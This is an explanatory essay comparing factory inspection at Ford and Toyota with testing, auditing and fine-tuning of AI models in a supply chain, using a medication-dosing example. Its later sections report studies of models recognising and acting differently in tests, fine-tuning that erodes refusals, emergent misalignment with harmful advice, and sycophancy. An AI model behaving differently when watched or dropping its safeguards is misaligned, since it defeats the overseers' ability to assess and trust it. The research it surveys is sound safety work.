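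Supervisors were under pressure as well. The plant measured costs in minutes of labour, and Klann recalled that if a job took longer on Tuesday than on Monday, he went to find out why. A foreman who slowed the line so that men could tighten nuts properly would have had to explain a worse figure the next day. Trouble from loose nuts would appear later, perhaps in someone else's department. The incentive is clear, though none of these recollections measures how many defects the speed caused.

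### Ohno, Deming and the stopped line

After the Second World War, Taiichi Ohno, an engineer who developed Toyota's production system, objected to mass producers' habit of keeping the line running whatever happened. Workers who noticed a fault let it pass because they expected an inspector or a repair crew at the end of the line to fix it. By the time the fault got there, others had built on top of it, and the worker who caused it might have repeated the mistake many times.

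Ford and Crowther give the speed of the chassis line as six feet a minute, so a chassis took about 54 minutes to travel the line's 327 feet. With a new chassis every 96 seconds, about 34 were on the line at once. If a man began to fit front axles wrongly at operation 3, some 30 chassis could have had the fault by the time the final inspector saw and tagged the first, and the others would still have been moving down the line towards him.

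W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught Japanese managers from 1950, went further and told companies to stop depending on mass inspection for quality, because an inspector finds a defect only after the company has paid to make the part. A better inspector would have caught more of the bad axles, but Deming wanted managers to change the process so that workers did not make them.

At Toyota, a worker who finds a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. If they cannot solve it in time, the line stops and they look for the cause while the evidence is still in front of them and the fault may be in one or two cars instead of thirty.

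Mass producers avoided stopping the line because it wasted so much labour. On a line with 73 men, one idle minute wastes 73 minutes of labour, and by 1914 Ford needed only 93 minutes to assemble a whole chassis. Stopping isn't worthwhile if it only repairs one car, but it is if it removes a cause that would have spoiled many more. Toyota therefore trained its workers to keep asking why a fault had happened until they reached something they could change.

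Some writers defend Ford against the charge that he left quality to the end. Wilson (1995), in *Henry Ford's just-in-time system*, argues that between 1908 and the late 1920s Ford used many methods similar to later Japanese ones. van Hoek (2022), in *Lessons from CSCMP Supply Chain Hall of Famer Henry Ford*, connects Ford's leadership principles with those of Ohno and Deming. Ford's own claims about inspection support this defence. In *Today and Tomorrow*, he calls inspection the key to the company's production and says that more than 3 per cent of all employees were inspectors, who checked every part at every stage.

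That figure covers the whole company in 1926 and comes from a man advertising his methods, but earlier evidence points the same way. The contents list of Arnold and Faurote's book, which AbeBooks reproduces, names nine kinds of inspector, including separate ones for incoming materials, single operations and parts that others had already rejected. Ford was therefore looking for faults before the car was finished. Inspectors made up about 5 per cent of the workers on the chassis line and one in seven at the piston bench.

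Ford's use of inspectors came closer to what Ohno wanted than to what Deming wanted. An inspector at the end of the piston bench kept faulty assemblies out of the engines, which was much of Ohno's aim, although the final inspector on the chassis line still tagged defects while the line kept moving. Deming objected to relying on inspectors at all, and Ford relied on them heavily, employing them at every stage. Ford did sometimes improve the process as well. The department that made bushings scrapped about 3 per cent of its output in 1918 and 1.3 per cent by 1926, while its output per man more than doubled. Most of this improvement seems to have come from better machines, not extra inspectors.

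Ford still talks about inspection in both ways. An article on its quality programme (Ford, 2023) describes a trial at the Dearborn truck plant that gave more responsibility to the operators who build the vehicles. In the same article, John Roth, a manager of manufacturing quality, calls the plants "the last line of defense" and says they must flag a supplier's bad part because the customer "doesn't care whose fault it is".

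## What an inspection at handover can catch

Ford checked its cars at many points, so a later inspector could catch a fault that an earlier one had missed. A model that moves from company to company may also go through several checks before anyone uses it. The number of faults that reach the user depends on the share each check misses and on whether later inspectors examine the model themselves or rely on an earlier report.

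### Several checks in a row

Suppose that company B's medication model has 1,000 faults. B, C and D each test it, and each catches 80 per cent of the faults that are still there. B misses 200, C misses 40 of those 200, and D misses 8 of those 40. If B repairs everything the tests find, 8 faults reach patients. The share that escapes is the product of the miss rates:

escape rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

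Each *m* is the share of faults that one check misses. Here, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent.

The formula holds only if the checks are independent, meaning that C is as likely to catch a fault that B missed as any other fault. If C and D approve the model after only reading B's report, they catch nothing that B missed, and 20 per cent of the faults escape instead of 0.8 per cent, even though D has three approvals on file.

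The tests may not be independent even when everyone does honest work. Suppose that half of the faults are easy, and each test catches 95 per cent of them but only 65 per cent of the rest. Each test still catches 80 per cent overall, but just over 2 per cent of the faults get past all three, nearly three times as many as if the tests were independent. If B, C and D all use the same published questions, they will probably miss the same faults, and the share that gets through will rise towards 20 per cent. They would do better with different tests, even weaker ones. Three independent tests that each catch only 60 per cent of faults let 6.4 per cent through, less than a third of what gets through when three companies repeat one good test.

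Whether an inspection catches a fault also depends on when the fault enters. If D's software drops the word "pounds" from a patient's record, B and C cannot find the fault because neither of them has D's software. Only D's own test can catch it before it reaches the patient, and no test will catch it if D adds the faulty code after testing. The same applies to a base model that passes its developer's safety tests and then loses some of its safeguards in fine-tuning.

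### How many tests are enough

A manufacturer that buys 10,000 bolts rarely wants to test them all. In acceptance sampling, the buyer draws some bolts at random, tests them, and accepts the whole lot if no more than an agreed number fail. The strictest plan allows no failures. If a share *p* of the lot is bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen bolts all pass is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1 per cent of the bolts are bad and the buyer tests 300, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

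If 300 tests produce no failure, the buyer can put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate. This estimate uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of tests and works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The bound means that a batch with a higher failure rate would pass all 300 tests less than 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 1 per cent.

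In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. The table includes the sizes of two public test sets Kaur examined, which have 520 and 2,100 prompts.

| Tests, with no failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a model failing once in 1,000 uses would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 per cent | 97 per cent |
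| 300 | 1.0 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 520 | 0.57 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 2,100 | 0.14 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.10 per cent | 5 per cent |

A bound of 1 per cent may be good enough for some products, but if the clinics' app answers 10,000 questions about doses in a month, that bound allows for up to 100 wrong answers. C also reported only that the model got "nearly all" of its questions right. If that means 297 out of 300, the bound rises to about 2.6 per cent.

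The acceptable failure rate depends on the consequences of a failure. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a "failure budget" for each use of a model, which limits the number of failures per 1,000 requests and counts each critical failure as six low-severity ones. A clinic could then tolerate some wrong answers about opening hours but almost none about doses, a difference that a single overall score for the model would hide.

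Checking a limit on a model's failure rate takes many more tests as the limit gets stricter. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with no view either way. To tell a model that fails 1 per cent of the time from one that fails half as often, this regulator needs 915 tests without a failure. With the same comparison at a failure rate of one in 10,000, the regulator needs 92,097. B's pharmacists wrote several thousand examples by hand and could hardly write that many more for a test.

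Besides adding questions, testers can examine the failures. Kaur calculates that for rare faults, one observed failure provides more evidence than a clean run. With 520 prompts, this holds for failure rates below about one in 750. D should therefore ask to see the questions that B's model got wrong as well as the score. If all three wrong answers concerned children whose weight was given in pounds, D would learn far more from them than from the 297 correct ones.

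### Which questions belong in the test

The buyer of bolts can draw a sample from the lot because the whole lot is already in a warehouse. For a medication model, the equivalent of the lot is every question that parents and nurses will ask after the handover. Nobody can sample those questions in advance, so C has to guess what they will be.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tries to base a release decision on such guesses. A developer tests the system repeatedly on independent inputs from a fixed distribution of expected uses. The procedure is meant to limit the chance that users will meet a new kind of failure, defined as one that existing fixes would not address. Tracking new kinds of failure suits AI better than counting failures, since ten failures with one cause may need only one repair. But the guarantee does not cover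 uses missing from that distribution.

In the wrong-dose example, suppose that a tenth of D's records give the patient's weight in pounds, and that C asked 300 questions, all in kilograms, and found no failures. The 1 per cent bound then applies only to patients weighed in kilograms. C has no evidence about the others, and the model could be wrong every time. The overall failure rate could therefore be nearly 11 per cent, despite a perfect score on C's questions.

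A model that treats every weight as kilograms will probably fail almost any question in pounds, so five questions in pounds would have protected the child better than another 5,000 in kilograms. But they would have helped only if the fault was in B's model. D would have had to run a patient's record through the finished app to find out whether its own software had dropped the unit.

When a test contains the right kinds of question in the wrong proportions, the tester can correct for it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to re-weight results to match a system's expected use. If C asked 290 questions in kilograms with no failures and 10 in pounds with five failures, the raw failure rate would be 1.7 per cent. If a tenth of real records use pounds, the re-weighted rate would be 5 per cent. If C asked no questions in pounds, re-weighting can't help because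 there are no results for pounds to weight.

Near-copies cause another problem. If C wrote 12 questions and made 25 versions of each by changing the child's name or the drug, the answers within each group would tend to be right or wrong together. As a rough guide, Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 3.4 for groups of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1. C's 300 questions would then count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3.4 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

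Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. The difference is partly deliberate, since these tests imitate attackers and most users are not attackers, but a company can learn little from them about how a model will treat its ordinary customers.

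### A gauge and a test set

Ford's bushing gauge measured length, which determined whether a bushing would fit. A bushing's length stayed the same whether or not anyone was measuring it, so a bushing that passed once would pass again. Gauges had limits, because cars built entirely from parts that had passed still drove differently from one another. But within those limits, an inspector could trust the result for each part.

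There is no such gauge for a model's weights, so an inspector who wants to know how a model treats pounds has to prompt it and read the answers. One correct answer isn't enough, because many models can give different answers when the same question is repeated.

Test questions can also leak into training, because many test sets are on the internet with their answers. A model that has trained on a question may answer it correctly and still fail on a similar new one. If 60 of C's 300 questions had leaked, C would have only 240 valid tests and an upper bound of 1.25 per cent, but C would usually have no way to know. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test questions under controlled access, and that testers report how much results change when they reword a question.

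Models can often recognise a test, too. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Given a random test and a random example of real use, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. Needham and colleagues (2025) found up to 83 per cent, but they used a different collection, so the two studies alone do not show a trend.

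This measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. It is less clear how often models act on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that when a model's reasoning mentions being tested, this has little effect on its behaviour. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce kept tasks the same and changed whom the model seemed to be talking to. According to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Li and colleagues point out that a model could also behave worse in a test because it has worked out that its actions there will have no consequences.

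*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. The evaluator considered its own tests unreliable because the model had remarked so often that it was being evaluated.

How much it matters if a model recognises a test depends on the fault. A model that doesn't understand pounds will get the dose wrong either way. The danger is greater for faults the model could avoid by taking more care, such as skipping a check of the patient's allergies. A test might then show the model at its best, when D needs to know how it usually behaves.

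Some methods can get around a model's ability to recognise tests, but an inspector who can only send questions and read replies through an API cannot use them. In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then made it behave in a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

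### Maker, buyer and outside auditor

The maker of a model has the best access to it. Company A has the model's weights, the training data, the results of earlier tests and the engineers who remember why they changed something. It probably has the skill to inspect the model as well. But it has a financial incentive to release the model quickly, and it knows nothing about D's clinics or how they record patients' weights.

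D knows its patients and has the strongest reason to worry about a wrong dose, since the complaint will come to D first. But D sees only the inputs and outputs of B's API, and a chain of clinics may not employ anyone who knows how to test a model. B buys from A and sells to D, so it has reason both to inspect A's model closely and to present its own favorably.

An outside auditor such as C can have more skill than the buyer and less to gain from a sale than the maker. But even for an honest auditor, access and, to some extent, the test depend on the contract. B hired C and probably described the product in B's own terms, perhaps with weights in kilograms. If D had hired C, C could have started from D's records and might have seen "26 pounds" on the first day.

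The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* in September 2026, with more than 100 signatories. The signatories want evaluators who work inside the companies that build the most advanced models to have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, and to be able to publish what they find. They also want protection against retaliatory lawsuits, funding that continues after an unflattering report, and a guarantee that no payment depends on the findings.

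Auditors with good access to a company can find it hard to stay independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that documents are not enough: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." But he worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it harder to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

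They also doubt that companies will let auditors speak freely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting outside evaluators publish their findings but letting the company remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. He says the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The open letter accepts redactions only for a limited time and for a short list of reasons.

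Skill is another obstacle. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, or nobody will be able to audit that role's work. Few buyers could afford such a team, but an outside auditor that serves many clients has a better chance of building one.

The two factories had an easier task. The Venetian state inspected rope for its own ships, and Ford inspected pistons for its own engines. If a bad part got through, another department with the same owner bore the cost. Ford also bought materials from other companies, but its inspectors could examine them directly. D can't examine the inside of B's model through an API or watch the pharmacists write their examples.

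Under common ownership, the people who lost money from a defect could also spend money to prevent it, though the Arsenal's stolen timber and Ford's fast lines show that this didn't guarantee good inspection. In the AI chain, a better test by A might save D a lot of trouble but earn A nothing, unless D or B can pay for it or insist on it.

### The auditors that six companies have promised

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its most advanced models during training and use, an internal team to check that those controls work, an external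 auditor or evaluator to assess them independently, and a committee of independent directors to receive all the reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

The accord had no deadlines at first. After a meeting in December, the companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first committee meetings by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

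Of the four layers, only the controls necessarily examine the model itself. The internal team checks the controls, and the directors read reports. This is useful, because a control that somebody has switched off catches nothing. But if the controls work as designed and still miss 20 per cent of dangerous behaviour, confirming that they work doesn't reduce the 20 per cent. An auditor who ran separate tests and caught 80 per cent of what remained would reduce it to 4 per cent. How much the four layers catch therefore depends heavily on whether the auditors test the models or mainly review the companies' own evidence.

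The accord would do little for D's patients in any case, because an auditor at A could meet all its requirements without checking a child's dose. The accord covers companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, and its controls focus on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.

The quality of the auditors is uncertain too. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece on what its headline calls a "giant loophole" in the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. Krywko reports that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit. AI auditors have nothing comparable to Johansson's steel blocks, which Ford could use to check a suspect gauge.

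The European Union has focused on how companies divide responsibility internally. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model providers to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In ordinary risk management, the managers whose work creates a risk own it, other staff support and monitor them, someone more independent gives assurance that the arrangements work, and the board oversees it all. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's technology department, explains that providers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. That requirement may matter as much as the titles, since Ford's final inspector also had a clear responsibility but at most 96 seconds for each chassis.

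These roles help prevent what happened at Ford, where three men shared the work on one bolt and nobody was responsible for the joint. But they divide responsibility only within one provider, so it remains unclear whether A, B or D should have tested for pounds.

### Who can refuse a model

The inspector at Ford's piston bench could keep a bad assembly off the engine line, but an AI auditor usually has less power. Mascellino describes nothing in the accord that would let the external auditor stop a release, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment could withhold its opinion, but that stops a release only if the developer has agreed beforehand not to go ahead without it.

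*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, lets companies design their own ways of managing risk but makes them disclose the evidence and empowers public bodies to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Such laws give outsiders a better chance of discovering that a company's tests were poor, but verifying a company's claims is different from approving its model before release.

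Each company in the medication chain can refuse something. A can decide not to publish its weights. B can choose another base model, though a few suppliers dominate the market. C can refuse to write a favourable report, but B can then look for another tester. D has the most useful power, because the app reaches no patient unless D switches it on, and D can make its own test a condition of paying B.

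D also has the least access to the model and perhaps the least skill in testing it. It could still write down a few requirements that its staff understand well, such as correct doses for 50 patients from its own records, some with weights in pounds, and test the finished app against them. It would need to repeat the test whenever B changed the model behind the API. D could reject a new version that failed without closing the app only if B had kept the old one running.

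## How fine-tuning changes a model that has already passed

Fine-tuning changes the model that passed inspection, so the earlier results may no longer hold. When a worker at Highland Park bolted a magneto to an engine, the pistons stayed the same size, so the inspector's result for them still held. Fine-tuning is more like an Arsenal carpenter trimming a rib to fit a hull. But trimming one end of a rib doesn't change the other end, while the weights that company B adjusts to improve the model's answers about medicines also help produce its answers to other questions.

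Some of those answers are refusals. Developers train a model to decline harmful requests, such as a question about how much of a drug would kill a person. That training changes the model's weights, and B's fine-tuning can change the same weights again. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that fine-tuning rewards a model for doing the new task, not for staying safe. If B's examples include no harmful requests, nothing in the training corrects the model when its refusals weaken.

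Many modifiers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which looks more like bolting on a part. They freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the fine-tuned model uses

W′ = W + sUV

where U and V are two narrow tables of new numbers and s is a scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and U and V are 16 numbers wide, the modifier trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. It can also remove the addition later and get the original model back. But while the addition is in place, the product UV can shift all 16.8 million weights, so it can affect any answer the model gives.

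### What harmless training can cost

In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data are harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper and three later ones as evidence that 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how severely fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The researchers trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight chat model from Meta, on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The model gave harmful answers to 6.2 per cent of a set of harmful requests before the training and 75.4 per cent afterwards. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent. Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent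 this. Two versions of Llama that had received it gave no harmful answers at first, but training on 100 Alpaca examples raised their rates to 86 and 60 per cent.

These models lost general knowledge as well as their refusals. Llama's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 69 to 55 per cent, and to 28 per cent after training on 5,000 examples, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Few modifiers would try to sell such a model. The results with LoRA are more worrying for B. After 100 examples, the model gave harmful answers to only 2.4 per cent of the requests, fewer than at the start. After 5,000, it did so for 45 per cent, but its knowledge score had dropped by only about three points. B has several thousand examples, and a test of medical knowledge alone might not detect such a change.

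How much harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals depends on the kind of data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to make 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. In the main set of LoRA runs, this happened in all 21 runs with Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, in 18 of 21 with another collection of instructions, and in 15 with a collection of coding instructions. It happened with only one model trained on school maths problems, and with none trained on medical exam questions. This is mildly good news for B, but its pharmacists wrote their own questions and answers, which may resemble general instructions more than an exam.

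The effect of fine-tuning also varies by chance. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds, which set things like the order of the examples. The three results for the same model and data typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26. A test result therefore applies only to the file the tester examined. If B loses that file and repeats the training with the same data, it has a new model to test.

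Fine-tuning on ordinary business tasks seems to do less damage on average. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, fine-tuned five models on each of four tasks, such as sorting news by topic and judging whether a review is positive, with 9,000 examples per task. The average rate of harmful answers rose from 32.2 to 39.9 per cent, but individual results varied widely. One small Qwen model went from 41 to 60 per cent after learning to sort news, while Llama 3 8B improved slightly, from 37 to 34 per cent, after learning to answer yes-or-no questions about a text.

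These researchers all made their own fine-tunes, but *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested models that other people had published, using 15 benchmarks and 12,538 prompts. Compared with the official chat model, eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B scored 4.9 points lower on safety on average, while four fine-tunes of Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.7 points higher. One of the eight Llama models is a version from before Meta's chat training, so it is not a fine-tune of the chat model. Without it, the average loss is about 3 points. Both sets also include models that someone made unsafe on purpose, so the averages do not show what someone who is not trying to weaken safety should expect.

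One Qwen fine-tune gained 18 points on safety but lost 30 on a separate measure because it refused so many harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless to a parent who needs to know a medicine dose.

### Why refusals weaken

Qi and colleagues suggested two causes, forgetting and a tension between being helpful and being harmless. Cao and colleagues looked for signs of forgetting. For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal activations whether a request is harmful. They then applied it, unchanged, to that model's fine-tuned versions. Applied to activations at the end of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned versions, including one that complied with 92 per cent of the harmful requests.

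The change appeared a few steps later, at the last position before the answer. In the models with weakened refusals, the probe's separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38 per cent of its original size, compared with 87 per cent in the other models. The fine-tuned models apparently still contained the information that a request was harmful, but that information led less reliably to a refusal. A probe can show only that information is present, not that the model uses it. This probe also worked less well on requests from sources it had not been trained on.

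Guo and colleagues tested the cause more directly. As a fine-tuned Llama began to answer a harmful request, they replaced the activations in its last layer with those of the safe version. This restored 97 per cent of the safe version's preference for refusing over complying. Putting the fine-tuned model's activations into the safe version made it favour complying. Two groups reached similar conclusions by different methods, so there is better evidence that fine-tuning disrupts the path from a harmful request to a refusal than that it causes forgetting, at least in the fairly small open-weight models they studied.

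Screening the training data can reduce the harm from fine-tuning, but B can't declare its model safe just because the data looked safe. Some researchers have blamed examples that change the weights in ways that conflict with the earlier safety training. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict of this kind, and Llama still gave harmful answers 53 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a random 100. With a second way of choosing examples, the low-conflict set did more damage than the random one to the most heavily safety-trained model.

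Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked the weights of Qwen3 8B during training on 5,000 harmless examples. The weights moved steadily in the direction that training on harmful data would have taken them. For most of that distance, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. It then dropped below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly. A modifier who tested the model halfway through could have got a good result shortly before the drop.

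### Proving that a fine-tuned model is still safe

D could reasonably ask B to prove that its version is as safe as A's original. Research from Canada's National Research Council suggests that B could do honest work and conclude either that it is or that it isn't. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets with several LoRA settings, then tested the resulting models on 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks.

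After training on maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B looked much safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Results also depended on the judge. One AI model judged whether an answer was harmful, and another judged whether it did what the user had asked. Between the first and fifth pass through a set of general instructions, the smallest Llama gave harmful answers less often but complied more often. Both can be true because a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe advice, but a company could report whichever result it preferred.

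Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to a harmful request with a single letter, and the judge often marked this as unsafe. A model that does this is broken, but its reply doesn't help anyone commit a crime. One such model, a version of Qwen3 4B, scored 49 per cent harmful, up from 27 per cent before fine-tuning.

The choice of judge can change the measured rate of harmful answers more than fine-tuning does. In *SafeGene*, the main judge found that fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful answers to about 43 per cent of requests. A second judge, assessing a sample from the same benchmarks, found 80 harmful answers in 2,400, or about 3 per cent. Both judges still found that fine-tuning had made the model less safe. D should therefore put little trust in a single percentage and ask B to run A's original model through the same test with the same judge.

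The test also has to be large enough to show a difference. In the Canadian study, the most accurate version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on maths problems gave harmful answers 6.9 per cent of the time, compared with 5.1 per cent for the original. On 300 questions, that would be about 21 harmful answers against 15, which could easily be due to chance. On all 1,840, it is about 128 against 94, which is harder to attribute to chance.

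B and D should agree on the benchmarks and the judge before anyone sees a result. The test should include harmless questions, to catch a model that refuses too much, and somebody should read a sample of the answers. The test should also use the finished model, because a result from the middle of training can overstate or understate its safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually got worse in the first two passes through the data and then improved, almost the reverse of the late collapse in Qwen3 8B.

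Even then, most of these tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. They would not reveal that it treats pounds as kilograms.

### When a narrow lesson has broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to the training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, some of which suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that it did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the model learned to write flawed code, as well as on the code itself.

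Later studies found the same effect after training on bad advice in several fields, but its size varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause it. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the subject of the training. For each behaviour, they calculated

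shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceived users in 20 per cent of answers before fine-tuning and 60 per cent afterwards would have a shift of 0.5, because it moved halfway to the worst possible score. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Larger models were not consistently safer. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be due to incompetence. Qwen's small shift may have more to do with LoRA, which could not reach a large part of that model's unusual design.

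The usual test for emergent misalignment consists of eight open-ended questions. The models trained on insecure code scored zero on it on average, even though their shift on discrimination was 0.18, so a modifier who asked only those eight questions would have missed the shift.

B has some reason for comfort. Domingues and colleagues also trained models on good answers to the questions in 12 of the 13 datasets, and these models showed almost no shift. B's pharmacists were trying to write good answers, and a few honest mistakes among thousands are very different from a dataset full of bad advice. The danger is greater if B uses unchecked examples that it bought or had another model write.

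The cause is still in dispute. One explanation is that a model already contains something like a bad character, learned from its training text, and that narrow training brings it out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides good evidence for this. The researchers found a pattern of activations linked to such a character in a model that had not been fine-tuned. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could also use a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If these findings hold, part of the fault is already in A's model before B fine-tunes it.

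### Faults that survive from the base model

A base model can also pass on more ordinary faults. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that fine-tuned models inherit some of the security weaknesses of their base model. A problem with units would probably be inherited too. Fine-tuning corrects mistakes that the examples expose, and if all of B's examples use kilograms, they never expose a mistake with pounds.

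Later training can change the faults a model inherits from its base. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) studied when models give in to a user's stated opinion. Models from the same base gave in on different questions if their developers had trained them differently afterwards. A late stage of a model's own training best predicted where the finished model would give in, and the base model was usually the worst predictor. However, the base predicted much more for some models that had gone through only one kind of later training.

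B therefore can't assume that A's list of known faults describes its own version. Fine-tuning may have removed some faults and added others. The list is still a good source of test questions, because B can easily check its own version for each fault.

### Changes that involve no new training

A modifier often compresses a model before selling it. Quantization stores each weight with less precision, which makes the model cheaper to run. With four bits per weight, for example, each stored number can take only 16 values. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* warns that nobody can yet reliably certify that a safe model is still safe after quantization, distillation, fine-tuning or merging with an adapter. If C tests B's full-size model and B then sells a compressed one, C's report describes a model that no patient will use. B can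 avoid this at no extra cost by compressing the model before C tests it.

D can change the system without changing the weights. Most apps send the model a set of standing instructions with every question. Suppose D adds an instruction to answer in one short sentence. The app might then stop showing its calculation, and a nurse who would have noticed "26 kg" in the working would see only the dose. Guo and colleagues found that making one fine-tuned Llama begin its answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate of harmful answers from 60 to 2 per cent. Other wording could probably make a model less safe.

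Other settings can affect safety too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite work in which changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, substantially changed the safety results. They also cite evidence that a model's safety can change when it draws on retrieved documents, such as drug leaflets that D's app might look up.

Adding a tool can change the consequences of a mistake. A model that only writes text can tell a nurse the wrong dose, and the nurse may question it. If D lets the model send prescriptions to a pharmacy, the same mistake may reach the pharmacy unquestioned. The tool also brings in new data, so a weight in pounds could reach a model that C had tested only with kilograms.

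D may not notice when the model behind the API is replaced, either by B or by A, whose computers run B's product. Even an improvement can cause trouble. For instance, an updated model that is better at following instructions might follow a badly worded one that the old version ignored.

### Repairs and their costs

A modifier can try to restore safety lost in fine-tuning. Wang, Kou and colleagues compared a safe model with a deliberately weakened copy, trained an adapter to make up the difference, and kept the parts that responded most to harmful requests. They could then add the adapter to several fine-tuned versions of the same model, adjusting only its strength in each layer. *NeST* (2026) instead identifies groups of neurons that matter for safety in the base model and briefly retrains them in each fine-tuned version. Guo and colleagues trained the damaged model on ten examples of safe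 answers.

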